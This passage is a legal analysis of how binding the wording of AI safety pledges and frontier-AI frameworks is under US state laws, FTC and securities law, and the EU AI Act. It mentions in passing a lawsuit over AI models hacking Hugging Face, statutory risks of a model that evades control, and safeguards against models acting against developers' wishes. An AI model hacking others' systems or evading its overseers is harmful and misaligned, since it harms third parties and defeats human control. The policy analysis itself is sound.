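| "Developers should test every new model before release." | Very little, since this is an opinion about what developers ought to do. |

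In a voluntary AI safety pledge, changing "commit to" to "shall" would add almost nothing, because both express a promise and neither makes the document a law. Changing it to "should" could remove the promise, so the choice of verb can still matter even when a pledge is voluntary.

Changing the pledges from the future tense to the present would help a critic most. A regulator can check a statement of fact such as "We have hired an independent auditor." The December deadlines may therefore matter legally after all, because companies will probably want to announce that they have met them, and a false announcement is easier to punish than a broken promise.

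### Deceiving customers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

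The FTC has used this power for decades against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies, even though no law had required most of them to make those promises. The closest precedent is probably Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data from Europe to the United States. American companies joined voluntarily, but the FTC could treat a false public claim to follow the rules as deception. It brought dozens of cases under Privacy Shield and its predecessor, many against companies that still claimed membership after it had lapsed.

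Unlike Privacy Shield, the AI pledges weren't designed for FTC enforcement, but the agency wouldn't need the companies' permission to use section 5. The 2026 accord helps the FTC's case a little, because its signatories wrote that they wanted to develop AI "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". A company might still argue that it made its promise to the government and that customers paid no attention, but it would have trouble denying that it meant customers to rely on the promise.

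A section 5 case would face three other difficulties. Only the FTC can bring one, so a disappointed customer would have to use a state consumer-protection law instead. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. It obtains an order, and large penalties follow if the company violates it, as when Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019. The FTC would also have to choose to act. Duball notes that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. This is weak evidence, since Trump was talking about people who misuse AI, but nothing suggests that the administration plans to enforce the accord this way.

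Vague words protect companies most in this kind of case. The FTC would have little chance of proving that a company's controls were not "robust", or that it had failed to empower its safety team "generally". It could much more easily prove that a company had no external auditor.

### Misleading investors

American securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about facts that would matter to them, in private share sales as well as on the stock market. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia are listed companies. In September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to go public, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. If one of these companies told investors that it had all four layers of control when it had only two, the investors could sue over any losses they suffered when the truth came out. They would usually have to show that the company knew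 the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

Promises of good behaviour are a poor basis for such a suit. In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected a case by shareholders of Hewlett-Packard, whose chief executive had resigned after breaking the company's ethics code. The judges called such a code "inherently aspirational", because it describes how people ought to behave and doesn't guarantee that they will. Courts would probably treat a safety pledge full of "should" the same way, but they might allow a suit over a specific claim about tests or auditors.

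Companies also protect themselves by warning investors. Anthropic's prospectus mentions possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and "significant and unpredictable legal claims". An investor who bought shares after reading that would struggle to claim they had expected a safe product. But a warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as a mere possibility. The same appeals court allowed a case against Alphabet to proceed on that basis in 2021, after the company had kept quiet about a security flaw. A developer that warns that its models might break into other companies' systems therefore risks misleading investors if the models have already done so.

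### Contracts and negligence

None of the three pledges is likely to be a contract, because a contract normally needs an exchange and the companies received nothing definite in return for their promises. Trump signed the 2026 accord but promised the companies nothing in it. American courts sometimes enforce a one-sided promise if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss, but a member of the public would struggle to show that they had changed their plans because of the Seoul commitments.

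A customer with enough bargaining power can make the pledge enforceable by copying it into its own contract. If a bank buys access to a model on the condition that the developer "shall maintain the four layers of control", the developer owes the bank a legal duty. In a dispute, the bank would have to establish what "operating as intended" means, so its lawyers should replace those words with a specific standard.

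In a negligence case, someone who has suffered harm argues that the company failed to take reasonable care. The victim can use the pledge as evidence of what precautions careful developers take, even if they never read it or relied on it. Six leading companies have now declared that these controls and audits are "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", which would make it harder for a developer without an auditor to argue to a jury that audits are unnecessary.

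In a negligence claim, "should" is almost as useful as "shall", because reasonable care depends on what a company should have done. A sentence too weak to be a promise, such as "developers should test their models", may still be good evidence of what the developer considered sensible.

Courts generally don't treat a company's own policy as the legal standard, partly because that would punish companies for setting strict rules. Keeping a pledge isn't a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held a tug company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios, even though most tug owners didn't supply them. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. The victim also has to show that the missing precaution caused the harm, which could be difficult if nobody understands why a model behaved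 as it did.

### Has anyone tried?

No regulator or private claimant appears to have brought a case over a breach of any of the three pledges. American agencies have punished false claims about AI, but mostly claims about what a product could do. In March 2024, for example, two investment advisers paid a combined $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI.

The closest case so far is a class action against OpenAI over its models' hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to emails obtained by The New York Times, OpenAI's executives had called for faster testing some months earlier, and the testing then went ahead without adequate security checks. OpenAI had signed the 2023 pledge, which includes red-teaming for cyber capabilities, so the claimants could have centred their case on a public promise.

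The claimants chose California's computer-fraud statute instead. They also cite the state's law on frontier AI to argue that OpenAI can't escape liability on the grounds that its models acted autonomously. This was sensible because a claimant who relies on a statute doesn't have to argue about whether "commit to red-teaming" was a promise, whom OpenAI made it to, or how much testing it required.

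## When does US law hold developers to their own safety frameworks?

A regulator usually has to show that a company deceived someone before punishing it for breaking a voluntary pledge. But the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and under it a large AI developer "shall write, implement, comply with," and publish a safety framework. A developer that ignores its own framework breaks the law, even if it misled nobody.

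Some summaries of the bill omit the words "comply with". The bill's official digest lists only "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish", and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) and a news article from a privacy association, IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map*, give the same shorter list. The omission has no legal effect, because the digest only summarises the bill, and the penalties section separately covers a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". But "implement" alone would have been weaker. A company could have argued that it implemented its framework by appointing staff and setting up reviews, even if it then ignored the framework for one important model.

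New York's *S. 8828*, which amended the state's RAISE Act, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same phrase.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Main duty | "write, implement, comply with" and publish | same | same |
| The framework describes | how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "in detail how" it "handles" them | how it "approaches" them |
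| After a material change | publish it with a justification within 30 days | same | same |
| Independent audit | none | none | every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | same as New York |
| Who can seek the penalty | state attorney general | state attorney general | state attorney general |

All three laws apply this duty to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. They define a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

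### What California lets a company write

SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, but mostly leaves the content to the developer. The subjects include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards against those dangers, the use of outside evaluators and the protection of model weights.

Nothing in SB 53 obliges a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it has found, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). A company has that duty only if it has written it into its own framework. The group goes slightly too far in arguing that a company could publish a framework that amounts to "we do essentially nothing". SB 53 defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, so a document that mitigated nothing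 would arguably not qualify, though one with weak protocols would.

SB 53 also lets a company change its framework whenever it likes. The company has to review the document once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public is therefore notified after the change, and no one has to accept the justification. Because SB 53 refers to the company's "own" framework without fixing a date, the reference is dynamic, and the legal duty changes with the document.

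The 30-day rule leaves unclear which version of a framework binds a developer between a change and its publication. Suppose a developer deletes a promise on 1 March, deploys a model on 2 March that the old version would have blocked, and publishes the new version on 31 March. The attorney general could argue that the old version still applied on 2 March, because SB 53 requires the company to comply with a framework it has published. The company would answer that the law plainly allows developers to make some changes before publishing them. The company's reading fits the 30-day rule better, though it would mean that outsiders can't tell which promises are in force on a given day. Under either reading, a developer can't cure a breach by editing the framework afterwards.

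### False statements and penalties

The law also forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they have followed their frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless mistake could still break the law. Unlike the Federal Trade Commission in a deception case, the attorney general doesn't have to show that the statement mattered to consumers.

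This rule matters more because companies have to keep making statements. Whenever a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the steps it took to fulfil its framework. A company that skipped a promised safeguard must either disclose that or leave it out of the summary, which may be misleading.

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the framework duty covers. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so it is unclear whether deploying one model for six months is one violation or many. The rule against false statements applies to every frontier developer, but the penalty section covers only the large ones.

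Only the attorney general can seek these penalties. The New York and Illinois laws also state that they create no private right to sue. SB 53 contains no such statement about the framework duty, and it preserves remedies under other laws. California's Unfair Competition Law lets people who have lost money through an "unlawful" business practice ask a court for an order or for their money back. A customer might therefore sue under that law, citing a breach of SB 53 as the unlawful practice. The company would reply that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the attorney general, and the customer would still have to show a financial loss.

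### What New York took out of the RAISE Act

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stronger than the law that will take effect. The governor signed the bill that December after negotiating an amendment, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

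The earlier text is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). The main changes were these:

| | Passed in June 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | a large developer "shall not deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk" of critical harm | no such ban |
| Safeguards | "Implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" | describe in detail how the developer handles "applying mitigations" |
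| The company's own document | "Implement a written safety and security protocol" | "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework |
| False statements | a ban on "knowingly" making them | no "knowingly", but an exception for reasonable statements in good faith |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders | "injunctive or declaratory relief" | the section on violations provides only for penalties |

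The nearest thing to the deployment ban in the final text is the statement in the legislative findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". An operative duty worded with "shall" has become an introductory observation worded with "will", which can guide interpretation but imposes no obligation. California's findings include almost the same sentence.

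Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the deleted ban under the heading "Strict Liability". The heading is misleading because strict liability means liability without fault, and the ban covered only "unreasonable" risks. The ban was closer to a negligence standard, and a court would have had to decide how much risk was reasonable. Developers could fairly object that nobody had settled this for frontier models, but a court would have judged every developer by the same standard, whatever its own framework promised.

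The amendment strengthened two duties. The final text explicitly requires developers to "comply with" their frameworks, where the earlier version used only "implement", and the attorney general no longer has to prove that a company knew its statement was false. The phrase "in detail" also gives New York a better case than California against a framework that lacks detail. Overall, though, the legislature replaced a general duty to be safe with a duty to keep specific promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the RAISE Act in November 2025 for requiring reasonable safeguards and forbidding unreasonably risky releases, but within a few months the governor and the legislature had removed both provisions.

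### What an Illinois auditor will check

Illinois is the first state to require developers to pay for an outside audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) says Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* dates the signing to 7 July and notes that California and New York have no equivalent audit requirement. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers don't have to write and comply with a framework, or undergo audits, until a year later.

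The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted documents, although the company may forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The report has to cover:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks;
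- any material deviation, with an explanation and the reason for it;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework;
- how the auditor worked and what information it reviewed.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. That makes the audit more useful to outsiders than the one in the 2026 White House accord, which doesn't require companies to publish anything. A developer that skips the audit faces the same penalties as one that breaks its framework.

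The word "substantially" will let auditors overlook small departures from the framework. The more serious limit is that the auditor checks compliance and does not judge whether the framework is good. If the framework permits a risky deployment, the auditor can report that the company followed it.

### Two developers and one missing safeguard

Suppose two developers train equally dangerous models. Both plan to add a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. The filter isn't ready on launch day, and both deploy anyway. Their frameworks differ in one sentence:

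- Developer A: "We will not deploy the model without the filter."
- Developer B: "We aim to have the filter in place before we deploy the model."

To make a case against Developer A, the attorney general needs only the framework, the launch date and proof that the filter was missing. Outside SB 53, "will" might be a promise or only a prediction. SB 53 largely settles that question by giving "will" the force of "shall", because a company can't "comply with" a prediction.

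Developer A could still argue in its defence that a simpler filter met the description, or that it had amended the framework before launch. If it had announced that it followed its framework, that statement would be a second violation.

Developer B's commitment creates an obligation of conduct, like Article 4.2 of the Paris Agreement, so the attorney general has to show that the company didn't really have the aim it stated.

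| What the evidence shows | Developer A, "will not deploy without it" | Developer B, "aim to have it in place" |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers worked hard on the filter but ran out of time | breach | probably no breach |
| Nobody had a budget or deadline for the filter | breach | arguable breach, because the company took no steps towards its aim |
| Managers dropped the filter months earlier and left the sentence online | breach, and probably a misleading statement | probable breach, and probably a misleading statement |
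| The company removed the sentence before launch and published the change with a justification | probably no breach | probably no breach |

Most of the evidence against Developer B would be internal, such as emails, schedules and budgets, so employees may be the attorney general's best source. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. From 2028, an Illinois auditor could also ask Developer B for proof that it had tried.

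The attorney general could also argue that "we aim to" doesn't describe how Developer B applies safeguards. This would be a claim that the document is inadequate, not that the company broke a promise. The argument is stronger in New York, where the description has to be "in detail", but Developer B could defeat it by adding a detailed description of the filter and keeping the words "we aim to".

The difference in penalties is modest. If both developers launch in all three states in February 2028, and Developer A also falsely announces that it followed its framework, Developer A commits two violations in each state. The maximum penalties would be $2 million in California, $4 million in New York and $4 million in Illinois, if the courts treat the false announcement as a later violation. Developer B might pay nothing. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have allowed a $10 million penalty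 in New York alone for a first violation. Under that version, both developers' liability would also have depended on whether deploying the model without the filter created an unreasonable risk.

A dispute of this kind arose within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards in case the model acted against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but was confident that it had complied. OpenAI had written the disputed phrase itself and could clarify it in the framework's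 next version.

### How three companies reworded the promise to stop

The promise to stop developing or deploying a model when its safeguards aren't ready is probably the most demanding one in any framework. Anthropic has reworded this promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Company and version | The promise |
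|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safety measures fall behind |
| Anthropic 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to May 2025 | "we will pause training" if a model needs a security standard that isn't ready |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | delay only if Anthropic is leading the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant |
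| OpenAI beta, December 2023 | only models with a risk score of "medium" or below after safeguards "can be deployed", and only those at "high" or below "can be developed further" |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | models with "High" capability "must have safeguards" before deployment, and those with "Critical" capability also need them during development |
| Google DeepMind 1.0, May 2024 | "we would put on hold further deployment or development", or add other protocols |
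| Google DeepMind 2.0, February 2025 | the response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | safety reviews before release at dangerous capability levels, now also before large internal uses of models that could speed up AI research |

Anthropic made the largest change, and did so openly. Earlier versions of its framework promised a pause by default, with exceptions that depended on what other developers did. Version 1.0 envisaged loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless bad actor. Version 2.0 said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 made Anthropic's own position in the AI race part of the ordinary test for a pause. The company argued that if careful developers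 stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In exchange, Anthropic promised regular public reports on the risks of its models.

The argument is reasonable, but competitors were already racing in 2023, when Anthropic made the original promise, and a promise to stop matters most when a company has the most to lose by stopping. The new version is also much harder for outsiders to test, because nobody can easily prove which company is ahead or what its leaders consider significant.

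OpenAI's 2025 revision changed the structure of its commitment more than the verb. "Must" is as strong as "can only", but the company now had to judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI also said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It announced this openly and promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, acknowledge any adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

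Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that the same revision also stopped requiring tests of fine-tuned versions of the company's models unless it planned to release their weights, and that OpenAI's list of changes didn't mention this. Anyone could find the difference by comparing the two documents, but most people read only the list.

Google DeepMind's rewording is the closest parallel to Paris. In 2024 it wrote that it "would" put a model on hold or take other precautions. Its 2025 plan "may involve" a hold, so the company could follow it without ever holding a model. Its announcement of the new version highlighted stronger security recommendations, a more consistent procedure for safeguards and work on deceptive AI, but not the change from "would" to "may". The first version had already allowed an alternative to a hold, though, and the second required an internal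 governance body to approve the safety case before a general release. Google DeepMind did explain one general reservation, that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

Some public revisions also come at convenient times. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply, so that it no longer covered some employees who already had access to sensitive systems. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Anthropic recorded the change in its public log, and SB 53 would allow such a change today if the company published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

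SB 53 would make a quiet rewording riskier. A change from "would" to "may" in a promise to stop is surely material, so the company would have to justify that change and could not just publish the new version with an explanation of other changes. But the law doesn't define "material", and a company that had buried a change would probably argue that it was only a clarification.

### Does binding a framework make it vaguer?

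A company that writes "we will not deploy" takes on a legal risk that a company writing "we aim to" mostly avoids, which gives companies a reason to choose the weaker wording. Since SB 53 sets no minimum standard for these commitments, it may punish the developers that make the clearest promises and leave the evasive ones alone. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a company can quickly drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy, which makes the incentive worse.

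The three frameworks are weak evidence for this theory. Google DeepMind softened its promise in February 2025 and OpenAI revised its own that April, months before California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September. Both companies may have expected some regulation, but competition explains the changes at least as well, and they cited it as their reason for making their commitments conditional. Anthropic changed its policy after SB 53 took effect, but it also cited competition. These explanations don't rule out the theory, because companies would rarely admit to weakening a promise to avoid a penalty.

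Anthropic responded to SB 53 more clearly in December 2025, when it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If that division holds, Anthropic can promise more in the voluntary document than it would risk promising in the binding one. It could also weaken the voluntary promise, as it did two months later, without necessarily changing its legal duties.

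The division may not be complete, because the Responsible Scaling Policy also looks like a set of "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, which is how SB 53 defines a framework. The attorney general could argue that a company can't choose which of its protocols count. Anthropic would answer that the law requires "a" framework and that it has published one. The ban on false statements applies either way, since it covers any statement about managing catastrophic risk, in any document. It would prohibit a false claim that a safeguard exists, but probably not a sincere promise that the company later broke.

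Several duties limit how vague a binding framework can be. A developer must address all ten subjects, and in New York it must do so in detail. It must also report what it did for each new model and justify material changes. A company can still write "aim to", but these duties make it harder to then do nothing. The Illinois audits should help most, because an auditor who finds no work behind a vague sentence can publish that finding. But an auditor might struggle to test a promise with no measurable content, and could report that the company had substantially complied.

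On balance, making frameworks binding is still better than leaving them voluntary. A company can drop a precise voluntary promise as soon as keeping it becomes burdensome, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Even a vague legal duty requires some effort and gives investigators a reason to ask for evidence. But California and New York have made the strength of the law depend on how much each company is willing to promise. A minimum duty like the one New York deleted would reduce that problem, because a developer could no longer escape the main obligation by choosing a weaker verb.

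### What the federal bills would do

Congress could change these rules, and for much of 2026 it seemed likely to replace the state laws. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but considered it harmful on balance because it would displace so much state law.

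The sponsors narrowed the idea in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, this version would have taken precedence over new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Whether a law counted as new would have mattered to Illinois, whose governor had signed its audit law 17 days earlier. In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. That bill would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

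By December the main proposals had changed direction. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three of them, none of which would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would affect the importance of a company's own wording differently:

| Proposal | Main difference | Would the framework's verbs still matter? |
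|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | no binding federal safety standards | Yes, because the state duties to comply would still do much of the work |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | approval before the release of an advanced model | Less, because officials would decide whether the model was safe enough |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Less for victims, who could rely on the liability rule instead of a broken promise |

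The current proposals would mostly leave the state duties in place and add federal powers. None of them is law, and the earlier drafts show that sponsors can quickly change their position on state law. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) considers the California and New York laws possible prime targets. The order doesn't itself cancel any state law, so the agencies would have to persuade a court.

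A federal rule could also replace part of a state law without overriding it, because each state lets developers follow certain federal standards instead of its own. California and New York allow this only for incident reporting, so a developer that follows an approved federal standard in those states must still comply with its own safety framework.

Illinois drafted the same option more broadly. Its law treats such a developer as "in compliance with this Act", to the extent that it meets the federal standard. The federal standard must have equivalent rules on incident reports and independent audits, but it doesn't have to require developers to follow their own frameworks. A developer could therefore argue that meeting the federal standard satisfies the whole Illinois law, including the duty to follow its own framework. The attorney general would answer that "to the extent" limits the exemption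 to the subjects the federal standard covers. That is probably the better reading, but California avoided the argument by writing "this section" where Illinois wrote "this Act".

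## What happens to the wording when pledges enter the EU's AI Act?

In California, a developer can reduce its legal duty by writing "aim to" in its safety framework. The European Union's AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, puts the main duty in the law itself, so companies cannot change its wording. In the EU, the two developers who launched without their biological-weapons filter would both have to show that they had dealt with the risk, even though one had written "will not deploy" and the other only "aim to".

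The language of the voluntary pledges went into a separate code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. A promise can therefore gain legal weight in the EU without a change of verb.

### "Shall" in the articles, "should" in the recitals

The Act has 180 recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, followed by 113 articles. Drafters use "should" in the recitals and "shall" for duties in the articles. Article 55(1), for example, covers the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". Their providers, the companies that put them on the market, "shall" evaluate them, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth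 of California's threshold.

Recital 114 covers the same subject. Providers "should continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks", for example by "putting in place risk-management policies". This example is the closest the Act comes to a provision for safety frameworks from these providers, but it appears in a recital, and no article requires such a framework.

Recitals often use "should" to describe a duty that an article imposes with "shall", so the word doesn't necessarily weaken the duty the way it did in Paris. The difference between "should" and "shall" matters when a recital goes further than the articles, as this one does. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Casa Fleischhandel* (1989) that a recital can help interpret a rule but can't itself be a rule. In *Nilsson* (1998), it added that a preamble has no binding legal force and can't justify departing from the articles.

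The Commission therefore couldn't fine a company just for lacking a risk-management policy, but it could cite recital 114 to argue that a company without one had not really assessed and mitigated its risks. The International Court of Justice similarly used the "should" in Article 4.4 of the Paris Agreement to support a stricter reading of a duty elsewhere in the treaty.

### What signing the code means

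Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how. Codes of practice supply the detail, and Article 56 makes the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, responsible for arranging them. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the current code, hundreds of companies, academics and campaigners commented on it, and the final version came out on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters concern Article 53, which applies to general-purpose models of all kinds, and its safety and security chapter concerns Article 55.

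The Act gives providers three ways to show that they comply:

| Route | What the provider shows | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | it follows the code | it "may rely on" the code to demonstrate compliance |
| Harmonised standard | it meets an official European technical standard | the law presumes that it complies |
| Neither | "alternative adequate means of compliance" | the Commission assesses them |

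Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory gets less paperwork and more legal certainty than a company that proves compliance in another way. The law firm Freshfields calls the scheme "comply or explain" in *EU AI Act unpacked #19* (2024). In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission suggested that a company outside the code carry out a "gap analysis" comparing its own measures with those in the code, so a company that refuses to sign may still have to address the code point by point.

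Signatories also got a grace period. *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a note by the Irish law firm William Fry, reports that the AI Office would treat signatories who fell short as acting "in good faith" and would help them instead of penalising them. This period ends on 2 August 2026, a year later than the note states. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

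The Commission can now demand documents, test a model, ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

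The Commission can impose these fines for breaking the Act or defying the Commission, but not for breaching the code alone. Under Article 101, however, it "shall" take into account commitments made in a code when it sets a fine. The article doesn't specify whether a signature should lower the fine or a broken commitment should raise it.

### One promise, from Seoul to the code

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The promise came too late to shape Article 55 of the AI Act, because it became public on 21 May 2024, the same day the EU's governments gave the Act their final approval.

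The promise reached EU law through the code, whose first draft listed the Seoul commitments among its sources. Two revisions followed, *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025). Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the final safety chapter, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

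| Text | Operative words | Force compared with the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul, May 2024 | companies "undertake" to publish a framework | starting point: a voluntary promise |
| First draft, November 2024 | signatories "commit to adopting, implementing, and making available" a framework, which "shall detail" their policies | rose, because they also promise to carry it out |
| Second draft, December 2024 | the same promise, but "in order to fulfil their obligations under Article 55(1)" and "to the AI Office" | rose, through an explicit link to a legal duty |
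| Third draft, March 2025 | "commit to adopting and implementing" a framework of measures they "intend to adopt" | fell |
| Final chapter, July 2025 | "commit to adopting a state-of-the-art" framework, and "will implement" what it describes | rose |
| Article 55(1) of the Act | providers "shall" assess and mitigate systemic risks | legal duty, but with no mention of a framework |

The phrase "commit to" stayed in the code through every round of drafting. The one "shall" in the first draft's main sentence became "will" a month later. This change had no legal effect because the code is voluntary, but it did make the code look less like a statute.

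The phrase linking the promise to Article 55(1) mattered more. It implied that a company needs a framework to obey the Act, which is more than Article 55 requires. In the third draft, the experts dropped the phrase from all the safety commitments but kept a version of it for documentation and copyright. Article 53 explicitly requires documentation and a copyright policy, so the link was accurate there. The experts didn't give this as their reason, but it would be a good one. The final chapter lists the numbers of the relevant articles and recitals, including recital 114, under the neutral heading "LEGAL TEXT".

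In the second draft, the framework was to describe policies that the company "adheres to". In the third, it was to describe measures that companies "intend to adopt", which would have given a developer like the one that wrote "aim to" an excuse for not taking them. The final text, four months later, refers to measures that signatories "implement".

"State-of-the-art" is probably the most demanding addition. The second draft had the idea only in a subordinate measure, and said that a framework need not be the most thorough or the most conservative. The final chapter puts it in the main sentence and defines it as the forefront of the field, "beyond best practice", so a company can't meet the standard just by copying what its competitors usually do. The term works like a dynamic reference, because the standard rises as research advances even if nobody edits the code. The third draft's reference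 to the code itself was static in effect because, as the draft noted, signatories would still need to sign any update.

Under the final chapter, the company also defines measurable levels of risk in its framework, justifies the level it considers acceptable, and has the framework confirmed at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. The company gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of every version within five business days. Each update needs a changelog "describing how and why" the framework has changed. An edit like Google DeepMind's change from "would" to "may" in its promise to halt a model would belong in that changelog.

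The commitment to the public became weaker after Seoul, even though the commitment to the regulator became much stronger. In Seoul, the companies promised to publish their frameworks, and under the first draft signatories would have done so with some redactions. Under the final chapter, signatories publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. However, California now requires large developers to publish their frameworks.

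### External evaluation: the same verb with new exceptions

In Seoul, the companies agreed that their risk assessments "should" consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate". The AI Act doesn't go much further. Article 55(1) requires providers to test their models but doesn't mention outsiders, and recital 114 refers to "internal or independent external testing", again "as appropriate".

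The code went through larger changes:

| Text | Main promise | When a company can do without outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | "will ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" | no listed exceptions, but the general commitment applies "as appropriate" |
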